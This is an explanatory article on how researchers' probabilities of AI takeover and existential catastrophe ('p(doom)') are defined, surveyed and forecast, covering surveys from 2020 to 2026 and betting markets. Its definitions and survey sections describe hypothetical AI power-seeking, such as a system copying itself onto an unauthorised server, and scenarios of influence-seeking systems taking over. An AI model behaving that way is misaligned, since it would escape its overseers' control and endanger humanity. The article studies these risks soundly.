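# Researchers' probabilities of AI takeover and existential catastrophe: how they are elicited, predicted and compared

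## What is being estimated, and by whom?

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that AI systems will seize control of the world or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Some are alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Others build AI, run the companies that sell it, or make forecasts on many subjects. Their estimates range from below 1% to above 95% and are informally called p(doom), short for "the probability of doom".

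Researchers give different probabilities partly because they disagree about how AI will behave and how societies will respond, and partly because they are estimating different events or using different deadlines and assumptions. One person can therefore say 10% and another 50% without disagreeing.

### Credences and calibration

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. It doesn't have to be based on a count of past cases. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* uses the example of someone watching a match who gives team A a 20% chance of winning. Even if the teams have never met, that person should regard odds of 4 to 1 against team A as fair, because a $1 bet on A that returns a $4 profit breaks even on average (0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0). Numbers are also more precise than words, since "I'm optimistic" may mean a p(doom) below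 1% to one speaker and below 20% to another. However, the explainer acknowledges that a person's figure can drift with what they are thinking about, even without new information.

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A single outcome is little evidence of calibration, since rain after a 20% forecast does not show that the forecaster was wrong to say 20%. The catastrophe that p(doom) refers to has never happened, and most versions of it could happen only once, so any evidence about a speaker's calibration has to come from other questions. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is among the most famous, told CNN that anyone giving such probabilities is making a wild guess, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

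### Where the term came from

The earliest use of "p(doom)" that anyone seems to have found is from May 2009. In a comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk, the programmer Tim Tyler wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suggested attention-seeking as one reason. By "doom" he meant the end of the world from any cause. Tyler used the term again in 2010, about organisations that raise money by warning of disaster. A forum reader who searched for later examples found none until late 2021, when the alignment researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published discussion.

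The term "P(doom)" spread beyond online forums in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. That July, the philosopher Eisikovits wrote in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb* (2023) that executives and safety researchers had spent months offering "P(doom)" predictions. Eisikovits defined the term as the probability of a large-scale catastrophe, which includes outcomes much less severe than extinction. An Australian rock band named its record label after the term in 2024, and economists used it in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models growth under the threat of catastrophe and cites expert guesses from 0% to almost 100%. The term reached the general public in September 2026, when warnings from researchers at the AI company Anthropic spread to millions of people, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

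### The events that people call doom

Power-seeking is the least severe of these events. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, follows the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in defining it as an AI system's active efforts to gain and keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of a problem with its objectives. If a system copied itself onto a server it had not been given, for such a reason, that would count as power-seeking even if engineers soon deleted the copy. An AI takeover is a far larger event, in which AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies.

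Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future. A takeover could cause it, but so could people gradually handing decisions to machines until they can no longer take them back. Extinction is the death of every human, but writers set different thresholds for mass death. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population but leaves recovery possible. Others set the threshold at the death of more than half of humanity.

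Existential catastrophe is the broadest of these terms and the hardest to define. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but would not meet this definition, because humanity could recover. Toby Ord's later definition, which Hadshar quotes, is "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential".

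Both definitions include futures in which people survive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the examples of a nuclear war or pandemic that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. Extinction is also not always an existential catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually, at the latest when the universe runs down, so only premature extinction can count. On Greaves' account, the survival of the biological species does not matter if equally intelligent and sentient successors take its place. Even a non-sentient AI that replaced humanity might not have caused an existential catastrophe if it went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. Someone who finds such successors plausible could consistently give human extinction a higher probability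 than existential catastrophe, although existential catastrophe is usually given the higher one.

What counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on value judgements. Many writers treat premature extinction as enormously bad because of all the good lives it would prevent. Greaves notes that some theories of population ethics do not obviously support this, and that views giving strong priority to preventing suffering may reject it. The definition also affects whether a catastrophe has to last. If it is an event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, nobody living just after an AI-backed dictatorship took over could be certain that it was one, since the regime might still fall. A forecaster using this definition has to estimate both the chance of the takeover and the chance that it lasts. If the definition instead counts the loss of expected value,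 judged on the evidence available, the takeover can qualify at once.

The table sets out which events contain which.

| Event | What it always involves | What it can happen without |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | None of the events below | Takeover, deaths or lasting harm |
| AI takeover | Power-seeking | Mass death; lasting disempowerment, if people win control back |
| Disempowerment | A lasting loss of human control | AI takeover; mass death; existential catastrophe, if the future still goes well |
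| Mass death | The death of a large share of humanity | AI takeover; existential catastrophe, if survivors rebuild |
| Human extinction | Mass death, unless people simply stop having children | AI takeover; existential catastrophe, if worthy successors remain |
| Existential catastrophe | Permanent loss of most of the future's value | AI takeover, mass death or extinction |

Hadshar separates two of these steps when setting out the argument for AI risk. One premise is that power-seeking will lead to permanent disempowerment, and another is that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. A reader can accept the first and doubt the second. The forum post *Taboo P(doom)* argues for estimating extinction and disempowerment separately, because they plausibly call for different preventive measures and there is little reason to start with the same probability for each.

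In April 2023 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, published probabilities that ranged from 20% to 46% depending on the event. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* breaks them down. Christiano gave AI takeover a 22% chance, made up of 15 points for takeover by systems that humans build and 7 for takeover by still smarter systems that those systems build. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI, with 11 points from takeovers and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He put the chance that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up" its future in the same ten years at 46%. That total consists of 22 points for takeover, 9 for deaths without a takeover, and 15 for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia. The 11 points for deaths from takeovers are already included in the 22.

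Any of these figures could be reported as Christiano's p(doom), and lists of experts give different ones. The blogger Scott Alexander gave Christiano's estimate as 10–20%, probably meaning something close to takeover, in an essay read on the SSC Podcast (2023) a month before those figures appeared. Grey and Segerie give 46%, and *The Economics of p(doom)* gives about 50%. A reader who compared only the lists might conclude that Christiano had changed his mind dramatically.

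### Four things to fix

Researchers' probabilities can be compared only if each researcher specifies an event, a date and a set of assumptions. This can be written as P(E by T | C), the probability that event E happens by time T, given condition C. Each researcher must also say whether the number reflects only their own reasoning or also takes other people's views into account.

People often give a probability of AI catastrophe without a deadline. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses "p(doom)" to mean the probability that AI kills everyone at any point in the indefinite future. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mixes several time horizons. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind was asked about her own chance of dying from AI before 2100.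 Her colleague Shane Legg was referring to the year after something like human-level AI, and the entrepreneur Emad Mostaque specified "an undefined time period". The probability of a given event cannot fall as the deadline moves later, so these answers could differ even if all three people held the same views.

Christiano's ten-year period starts when someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, so its dates depend on when a person expects that to happen. The period ends in 2040 for someone who expects the technology in 2030, and in 2060 for someone who expects it in 2050. Such wording also comes close to assuming that the technology will arrive.

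Such assumptions make a probability conditional. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is P(A and B) divided by P(B). Suppose a researcher thinks superhuman AI has a 50% chance of arriving by some date and that, if it does, takeover by the same date has a 40% chance. If takeover cannot happen without superhuman AI, the unconditional probability is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The researcher could honestly report either 40% or 20%, depending on whether the estimate assumes that superhuman AI arrives. A later section covers such conversions.

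Forecasts also depend on what people will do about the danger, which is harder to specify. Christiano raised the 15% for human-built systems to about 50% when readers asked about a world that made no effort to avoid takeover, but doubted that "no effort" described a fully coherent situation. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* complained that giving only a number hides this dependence, as if the probability were a constant of physics. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same objection, pointing out that one person may give a high number because they think the world cannot prevent catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. The two would presumably give a government very different advice, despite agreeing on the forecast. The word "doom" adds to the confusion because "the probability that we're doomed" can suggest that the outcome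 is already fixed, when most speakers mean only the chance that something bad will happen.

Hinton gives a different probability depending on whether he adjusts for other people's views. If Anyone Builds It quotes him as saying in 2024 that he personally put the existential threat above 50%. The 10–20% that Axios and many others report is his estimate after giving weight to people who are less worried. Someone deciding what to believe may want the adjusted figure, because it uses more information, but someone averaging many experts should prefer unadjusted figures, because averaging adjusted ones can count the same person's reasons more than once. Suppose Ann's own reasoning leads her to 10% and Bob's leads him to 50%, and Bob moves to 30% after hearing Ann's figure. The average of their stated numbers is then 20%, while the average of their independent judgements is 30%.

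### Whose numbers people quote

Alexander's essay of March 2023 compared estimates from several kinds of respondent. The median machine-learning researcher in a large survey gave 5–10%, and the average person working on alignment gave about 30%. These figures came from different questions, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much the groups disagree. It still shows why attributing any one number to "AI experts" is misleading.

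Alignment researchers have usually spent the most time on the arguments for and against AI takeover, but many chose the field because the danger already worried them. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when respondents differ from the group they are supposed to represent. Their average estimate is good evidence of what alignment researchers think, but weaker evidence of what any well-informed person would conclude.

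Machine-learning researchers in general are a much larger group, and most work on making systems more capable or useful. Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that many had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety. Those least familiar with the concepts were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but it could equally be that people who find the arguments weak at first never read further. A survey taken at one time cannot show which explanation is right.

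Company leaders mostly give their figures in interviews, where they choose the wording. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase that specifies neither an event nor a date. Leaders know things about unreleased systems that outsiders do not. They also have products to sell and regulators to persuade, and it is hard to tell whether those interests raise or lower the numbers they give.

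Superforecasters are people with a documented record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Organisers of forecasting tournaments recruit them for their general skill with probabilities, and most have no special background in AI. Of these groups, they have the best evidence of calibration, but it comes from questions that had answers within a few years at most. Some people have both expertise and forecasting skill. For example, the top competitive forecaster on Alexander's list gave 35%, which is above the alignment average.

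Members of the public may interpret such numbers differently from the people who state them. Axios observed that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A passenger who heard the same figure from an aircraft maker's head of safety would get off the plane. When pollsters ask the public for a probability, some respondents may be reporting how alarmed they feel, so comparing their answers with those of people who work with credences every day requires particular care.

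The groups overlap, and people move between them. Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, later became head of safety at a US government institute, and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. If his 2023 figures still appear in a list as an alignment researcher's view, they are now also the figures of a director of one of the companies building the technology.

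## What do alignment researchers say when they are surveyed?

Most surveys about AI catastrophe go to AI researchers in general. The main exceptions are three surveys of people who work on AI risk, from August 2020, May 2021 and February 2026. Their median answers to questions without a near deadline range from 10% to 30%. None covers alignment researchers alone, because the organisers also invited people who work on strategy, governance or funding.

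### Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit known for its pessimism about alignment, sent two questions to about 117 people. The recipients worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI or the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four of them (about 38%) replied.

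Both questions concerned the chance that the future's overall value "will be drastically less than it could have been". The cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in the first question and "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" in the second. Neither question had a deadline. For the first, Bensinger told respondents to compare our future with that of a world that made an enormous effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working on safety for the equivalent of 200 years before advanced AI arrived. Someone who thought even this much research would be too little could give a much lower answer to the first question than to the second. One respondent gave 20% and 90% for roughly that reason.

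The mean answers to the two questions were about 30% and 40%, and the medians were 20% and 30%. Respondents ranged from one who answered about 2% to both questions to one who answered 98% and 96%.

Answers varied a lot by employer. On the second question, the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI averaged 80%, while those at OpenAI averaged 21%. Respondents who named an employer other than MIRI averaged 28%, and those who named none averaged 45%. Some who named no employer may also have worked at MIRI. Excluding the five declared MIRI staff would lower the overall mean only from 40% to about 35%.

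Technical researchers also seemed more worried than strategy researchers, who study how AI development might unfold and how institutions should respond. Bensinger counted the answers above 10% to the first question, leaving out respondents from Open Philanthropy and those who named no employer. Ten of the 15 technical researchers gave such an answer, compared with one of the four people who worked only on strategy. Four people are far too few to establish a difference between the professions. The combined share, 11 of 19, was smaller than Bensinger had predicted.

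Many respondents described their numbers as uncertain or unstable, and some had trouble with the wording. One answered 50% to the second question but said the answer would be about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another gave 56%, but 38% if the question was read literally, because the people deploying an AI system might have bad intentions and the world could be better off if the system ignored them. Readers also disagreed about "drastically less". Bensinger thought that losing 10% of humanity's potential would qualify, while others took the phrase to mean losing most of it. Bensinger had left the threshold vague, thinking that most AI catastrophes would destroy nearly everything of value and so the exact threshold would hardly matter.

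### A survey of scenarios, with lower numbers

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran a survey nine months before Bensinger's and reported it in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They invited 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 (56%) answered. They mainly wanted to know how a catastrophe would happen, so they asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to give probabilities to five scenarios and a catch-all category.

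In three of the five scenarios, AI systems act against human wishes. In the "Superintelligence" scenario, named after Bostrom's book, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In a scenario Christiano described in 2019, many systems accidentally learn to seek influence during training, and once they are capable enough, humanity dies out or permanently loses control. This scenario is the closest of the five to power-seeking. Christiano also described a slower failure, in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. The other two scenarios are deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by AI.

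The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for the catch-all category it was 20%. Respondents disagreed widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The median respondent put a total of 50% on the three scenarios in which AI systems act against human wishes. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers. On a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die), the median self-rating was 2. Of the respondents, 69% had lowered their probability for the Superintelligence scenario since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues point out that these people may still find its premises plausible but expect some other catastrophe to happen first.

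The same respondents put the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at a mean of 23% and a median of 10%. For the next 50 years alone, the mean was 12% and the median 5%. The overall estimates rose to a mean of 32% and a median of 25% on the assumption that effective altruists and like-minded people would do no further work on AI safety and governance.

These numbers are well below Bensinger's, even though the definition of catastrophe was broader. It included wars, misuse, and futures in which humanity survives but never comes close to its potential because it uses AI badly. In the LessWrong discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader pointed out that the definition seemed to include even a nuclear war that a well-designed AI could have prevented. One of the survey's organisers confirmed that they had intended this, but accepted that respondents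 might not have understood it. The gap is larger for catastrophes in which AI systems act against human wishes. A respondent at the median on both parts of the survey would give these about 5% (10% × 50%), while the median answer to Bensinger's second question, the nearest equivalent, was 30%.

Part of the gap probably comes from who answered. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the 2020 survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's. But that can't be the main explanation, because the median among Bensinger's respondents at other named employers was still 26%.

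The two surveys also worded their questions differently. One of the 2020 organisers suggested that "existential catastrophe" sounds less likely than a "drastically less" valuable future, even if the two mean much the same, and that some respondents may have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction. Respondents in 2020 chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, whereas Bensinger's typed in a number. Many of Bensinger's invitees also knew that he was very worried about AI, and some had been following the online argument that prompted his survey. Because the surveys differ in all these ways at once, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

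Bensinger's survey looks like the outlier of the two. A forum member who kept a database of published estimates ranked its results about fourth highest of roughly 15. Bensinger suggested that pessimists keep quiet in public because calling a risk large makes them sound like cranks, whereas someone who calls it small but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist. This may be true of named estimates, but it doesn't explain why anonymous surveys also produced lower figures. Anonymous respondents may still feel some of this pressure. One person who took the 2020 survey recalled feeling odd about answering 65% when respected colleagues would probably say 10%, but gave the higher number anyway.

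### The 2026 Summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security for leading figures in work on existential risk. In a February 2026 survey, the organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers.

The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but nine people gave 70% or more.

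The question did not mention AI, so these figures include other causes. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause and put most of their probability on indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One would not apply the term to a future in which "reflected human preferences" still had a major influence, even if today's humans were gone. Another counted only futures that preserved few or none of our values, which excludes deliberately handing control to a successor species that shared many of them. A third put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their own time even now.

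The probabilities researchers give for AI takeover and human extinction can differ widely. In the discussion of the results, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction. Multiplying these gives about a 9% chance of extinction by that route.

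The organisers also asked when there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25. This means differences in timelines account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, and with 59 people, a correlation this weak could be due to chance.

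When asked where the field should direct more resources, 43 of the 59 attendees chose the danger of people using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they slightly favoured devoting fewer resources to the risk of takeover by misaligned AI. When they gave their probabilities of disempowerment, some may have counted a permanent dictatorship as well as AI systems seizing power.

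### Whose views are missing

Critics soon objected to the sample. One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, told them to read memos by central figures who held those ideas, polled them, and presented the results as the views of AI safety leaders. These ideas are common in effective altruism and at two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The commenter estimated that the invitees represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

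One of the organisers accepted the description of the guests as fair for an event about existential risk, but thought the critic had overstated the influence of the memos, because attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. The organiser also thought the results showed a wide range of views. A second critic replied that other groups care about existential risk too, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study how AI systems and institutions interact, and Anthropic. One attendee estimated that about two and a half of these five groups were decently represented.

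The organiser has the stronger argument about the memos, at least for the probabilities, because the memos the critic mentioned were about what to prioritise. The critics are right about the guest list. Inviting more people from the missing groups would have widened the spread, but it might not have moved the median much, because MIRI staff and pause campaigners would probably have raised it and academics would probably have lowered it.

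The clearest gap in the Summit results is the lack of very low estimates, since nobody gave less than 5%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites estimates ranging from effectively zero, from the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, to 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. People who share LeCun's view have little reason to make a career of existential risk or attend a summit on it, and neither do people who expect AGI to be very far away.

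Even with a good invitation list, the people who reply may differ from those who don't. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* notes that in earlier surveys of AI experts, the least speculative people may have thought the subject stupid and thrown the survey away. Among people who already work on AI risk, the bias could run in either direction, though Bensinger noticed that respondents with high probabilities wrote more comments, so they may also have been more eager to reply. If the 73 people who didn't answer Bensinger's survey would have averaged 10% on the second question, the mean for everyone invited would have been about 21% instead of 40%, and if they would have averaged 60%, it would have been about 52%.

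### Safety staff at the AI companies

Safety staff at AI companies are an obvious group to survey because they see unreleased systems, but nobody seems to have published a survey of their probabilities in 2026. Instead, there is a petition and some personal statements. No respondent to Bensinger's survey gave DeepMind as their employer.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes a "real risk" that AI progress will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow development. The signatories were not all safety staff. A person could sign this with a p(doom) of 2% or 60%.

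That September, in a video described in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put it at more than 10% within the next decade. Both figures are minimums. They come from senior safety researchers who chose to speak out, so they don't show how many of their colleagues agree.

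*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that in an autumn 2026 survey of AI researchers more generally, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Researchers could favour this policy whether they assign a small or a large probability to catastrophe.

### Did opinion change between 2021 and 2026?

| Survey | Answers | Event | Deadline | Median | Mean |
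|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | 75 of 135 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | None | 10% | 23% |
| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | 75 of 135 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 of about 117 | Drastic loss of value from too little safety research | None | 20% | 30% |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 of about 117 | Drastic loss of value from AI not doing what its deployers intended | None | 30% | 40% |
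| Summit, February 2026 | 59; response rate not given | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

Comparing the Summit with earlier surveys is not a safe way to tell whether worry has grown or eased, because the events, deadlines and people all differ. The Summit's mean of 34% is more than double the 2020 survey's figure but slightly below the 40% from Bensinger's second question. Chance could also account for the gap with Bensinger's figure. Even if the 59 attendees were a random sample of the field, their mean would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way, which is as large as that gap.

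A real rise in these numbers also might not mean that researchers had become more pessimistic about alignment. Suppose that in 2020 a researcher gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2100, and gave catastrophe a 40% chance if it did. Their overall figure would have been 24%. If the same researcher is now almost certain that AGI will arrive by 2100, their overall figure is close to 40%, even though their view of what happens afterwards hasn't changed. Something like this may well have happened, since everyone in the Summit results gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2045.

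In both 2021 and 2026, some people who worked on AI risk gave answers of 5% or less and others gave 95% or more, so five years of rapid progress in AI did not bring them to a consensus. Finding out whether individuals changed their minds would require asking the same people the same question twice.

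## Can anyone predict researchers' answers, or their later changes of mind?

Anyone can check a forecast of a researcher's answer as soon as the researcher gives it, unlike a forecast of existential catastrophe, which can't be checked in time to be useful. Checking forecasts of researchers' answers shows whether people who work on AI risk know what their colleagues think. Many of them move their own credences towards those of colleagues they respect, and if they are wrong about what those colleagues believe, they may be deferring to a consensus that doesn't exist.

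Such forecasts also require people to separate what they believe from what they think others believe. The Forecasting Research Institute confused the two in 2025 when it reported results from LEAP, its panel of AI experts. It had asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as if it were the probability of the scenario. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute changed the wording after forum readers objected. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest something slower, the average answer would still be 23%, even though every expert thought "rapid" had no chance of being the majority verdict.

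### Guesses about Bensinger's survey

About six days before releasing his 2021 results, Bensinger posted the questions and methods in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, with the answers blacked out. He hoped readers would sketch the whole distribution of answers they expected, and worried that asking for a single number would encourage less informative predictions. After a reader asked for prediction boxes, he added six, which let readers enter their own probability and their guesses at the mean and median answers for each of the two questions.

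Three readers also discussed their guesses in comments. The table shows their figures for the first question, about a drastic loss of value from too little technical safety research.

| | Own answer | Guess at mean | Guess at median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper of a database of published estimates | 4% | 14% | 6% |
| Second reader | Not stated | About 20% | Not stated |
| Third reader | 20% | 18% | 10% |
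| Actual survey result | – | 30% | 20% |

All of them guessed too low. The database keeper gave the most detailed reasoning. He expected MIRI staff to average 40% and everyone else 7%, with MIRI supplying about a quarter of the responses. Respondents who said they worked at MIRI averaged 70%, those who named another employer averaged 19%, and MIRI accounted for 5 in 27 of those who named an employer. He was right that MIRI staff would be far more worried, but his guesses were too low for both groups. Overestimating MIRI's share raised the overall mean implied by his guesses from about 13% to about 15%, which brought it closer to the survey's result. Most of the estimates in his database were lower than the survey's results, so anyone relying on published figures would probably have guessed too low as well.

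He found it a bit odd that his own answer was so far below his guess at the respondents' mean, given that he expected them to know much more than he did. He explained the gap by saying that the survey would give MIRI too much weight, and that he also deferred to people who don't specialise in long-term AI questions. That makes the two numbers consistent, though he could easily have lost the distinction between his own view and his prediction if he had written down only one number.

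The second reader expected an average of around 20% on both questions, and would have been surprised by anything below 10% or above 60%. Both actual means were within that range. They had first tried to estimate each organisation separately, but gave up because it was too unclear who would reply. The third reader had expected other people to be less worried than they were, but their own answer was exactly the median. Afterwards they could not remember why they had expected this. They would have predicted better by assuming that the typical respondent agreed with them.

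Bensinger had made the opposite mistake in 2017. After talking to a researcher outside MIRI, he predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability of more than 10% to a claim much like his first question. In 2021 only 11 of 19 did. If the true share had been 80%, a random sample of 19 would have included 11 or fewer such people only about 2% of the time. Bensinger thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but accepted that he should have hedged more when he repeated the prediction.

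The database keeper had a low credence and guessed low, while Bensinger had a high one and guessed high. This fits what psychologists call the false-consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's views. But the third reader doesn't fit the pattern, and a handful of volunteers is too few to establish one.

### What alignment researchers think their colleagues think

AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, ran a larger test. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) asked roughly 125 alignment researchers to rate their agreement with a series of statements on a five-point scale. Each statement came in two versions, one beginning "I think" and the other "I think the alignment research community as a whole believes".

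The researchers were very good at predicting which lines of research their colleagues found promising. They correctly expected them to be most excited about evaluating models and about interpretability (working out what happens inside models), and least excited about theoretical work.

Their predictions were much worse on other subjects. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought the community did. They predicted that their colleagues would see advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research as incompatible goals, but most disagreed. They also overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much the community valued high intelligence over qualities such as a strong work ethic.

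One plausible reason for the difference is that research priorities are visible in papers, job advertisements and grants, while beliefs about timelines are mostly private. People who expect AGI very soon also have more reason to talk about it. Berg and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The survey compared agreement with statements, so it doesn't show how well researchers can predict each other's p(doom). But someone who wrongly thinks most colleagues expect AGI within five years will probably overestimate how much risk those colleagues see in the next decade.

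The respondents may also not represent "the community". AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong, and one reader who had started the survey and found it long suspected that the sample was far from what people picture when they hear "alignment researchers". If so, some guesses that were wrong about the respondents could have been right about the field. Still, even people in the community seem to find its opinions hard to judge. *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, which polled 15 alignment researchers as well as forum readers, reports that the people its organisers talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood.

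### Betting on the next survey

On the website Manifold, people bet play money on questions that users write, and the price of a yes-or-no question serves as the traders' combined probability. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a bet on the next survey by AI Impacts, a project that has polled researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. It pays "yes" if the median respondent gives more than 5% to an extremely bad long-run outcome from human-level AI. The median was 5% in 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), and again in 2023, although the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

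A median can stay the same while many people change their minds, especially when it is a popular round number. Suppose 40% of respondents answer below 5%, 15% answer exactly 5%, and 45% answer above it. The median is 5%, and it would rise only if the share answering above 5% grew from 45% to more than half. An automated account on Manifold gave the tendency of medians to stay at round numbers as a reason to bet on "no".

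Traders also disagreed about which survey counted. The 2023 survey would have settled the bet as "no", but in March 2026 the question's creator ruled that the 2024 survey would decide it. The price was around 60% shortly before the ruling and 69% by May 2026, so it partly reflected the rules of the bet. Some traders also argued that the median would rise only after a near-disaster or a sudden jump in AI capabilities. By 2026 neither could affect the result, because the respondents had already given their answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* had described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

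AI Impacts has now published the survey results that the bet's creator was waiting for. The announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but does not give the median that decides the bet. If the median is still exactly 5%, the 69% price will have favored the wrong outcome.

Another market looks more successful, but only if "average" means the mean. Manifold's *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?* stood at 20% in April 2025. Its creator found no suitable survey, so they polled 21 people at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and got a mean of 18.7% and a median of 10%. They had not originally said whether they would use each survey's mean or its median, and if they had chosen the median, the market would have been wrong by a factor of two. A sample of 21 is also too small to support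 firm conclusions about AI researchers.

The Manifold market *ML researchers' median probability of existential risk from AI*, which had only 14 traders, implied a median of 23%, more than four times the 5% in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. One trader pointed out that there was little to gain from betting on a number that would realistically fall between 5% and 35%. Another cited an informal poll of 58 people in an AI safety channel at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, which gave an average of 32%, but warned that this was too high. The respondents were interested in safety, and about half had chosen the lowest band, 0–20%, which the calculation counted as 10%. If everyone in that band meant a figure close to zero, the average would fall to about 27%.

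### How much can someone expect to change their mind?

To be consistent, a person's current probability must equal the average probability they expect to hold after learning more. Forecasts of other people's answers don't have this constraint. The database keeper could consistently believe 4% while expecting Bensinger's respondents to average 14%, but not while expecting that learning more would, on average, bring him to 14%.

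The rule is that today's credence should equal the expected value of tomorrow's. Suppose someone is about to learn whether some piece of evidence, e, is true. By the ordinary laws of probability,

P(E) = P(e) × P(E | e) + P(not e) × P(E | not e).

If they respond to the evidence as they now think they should, their credence tomorrow will be either P(E | e) or P(E | not e). The right-hand side is then the average of those two credences, weighted by how likely each one is.

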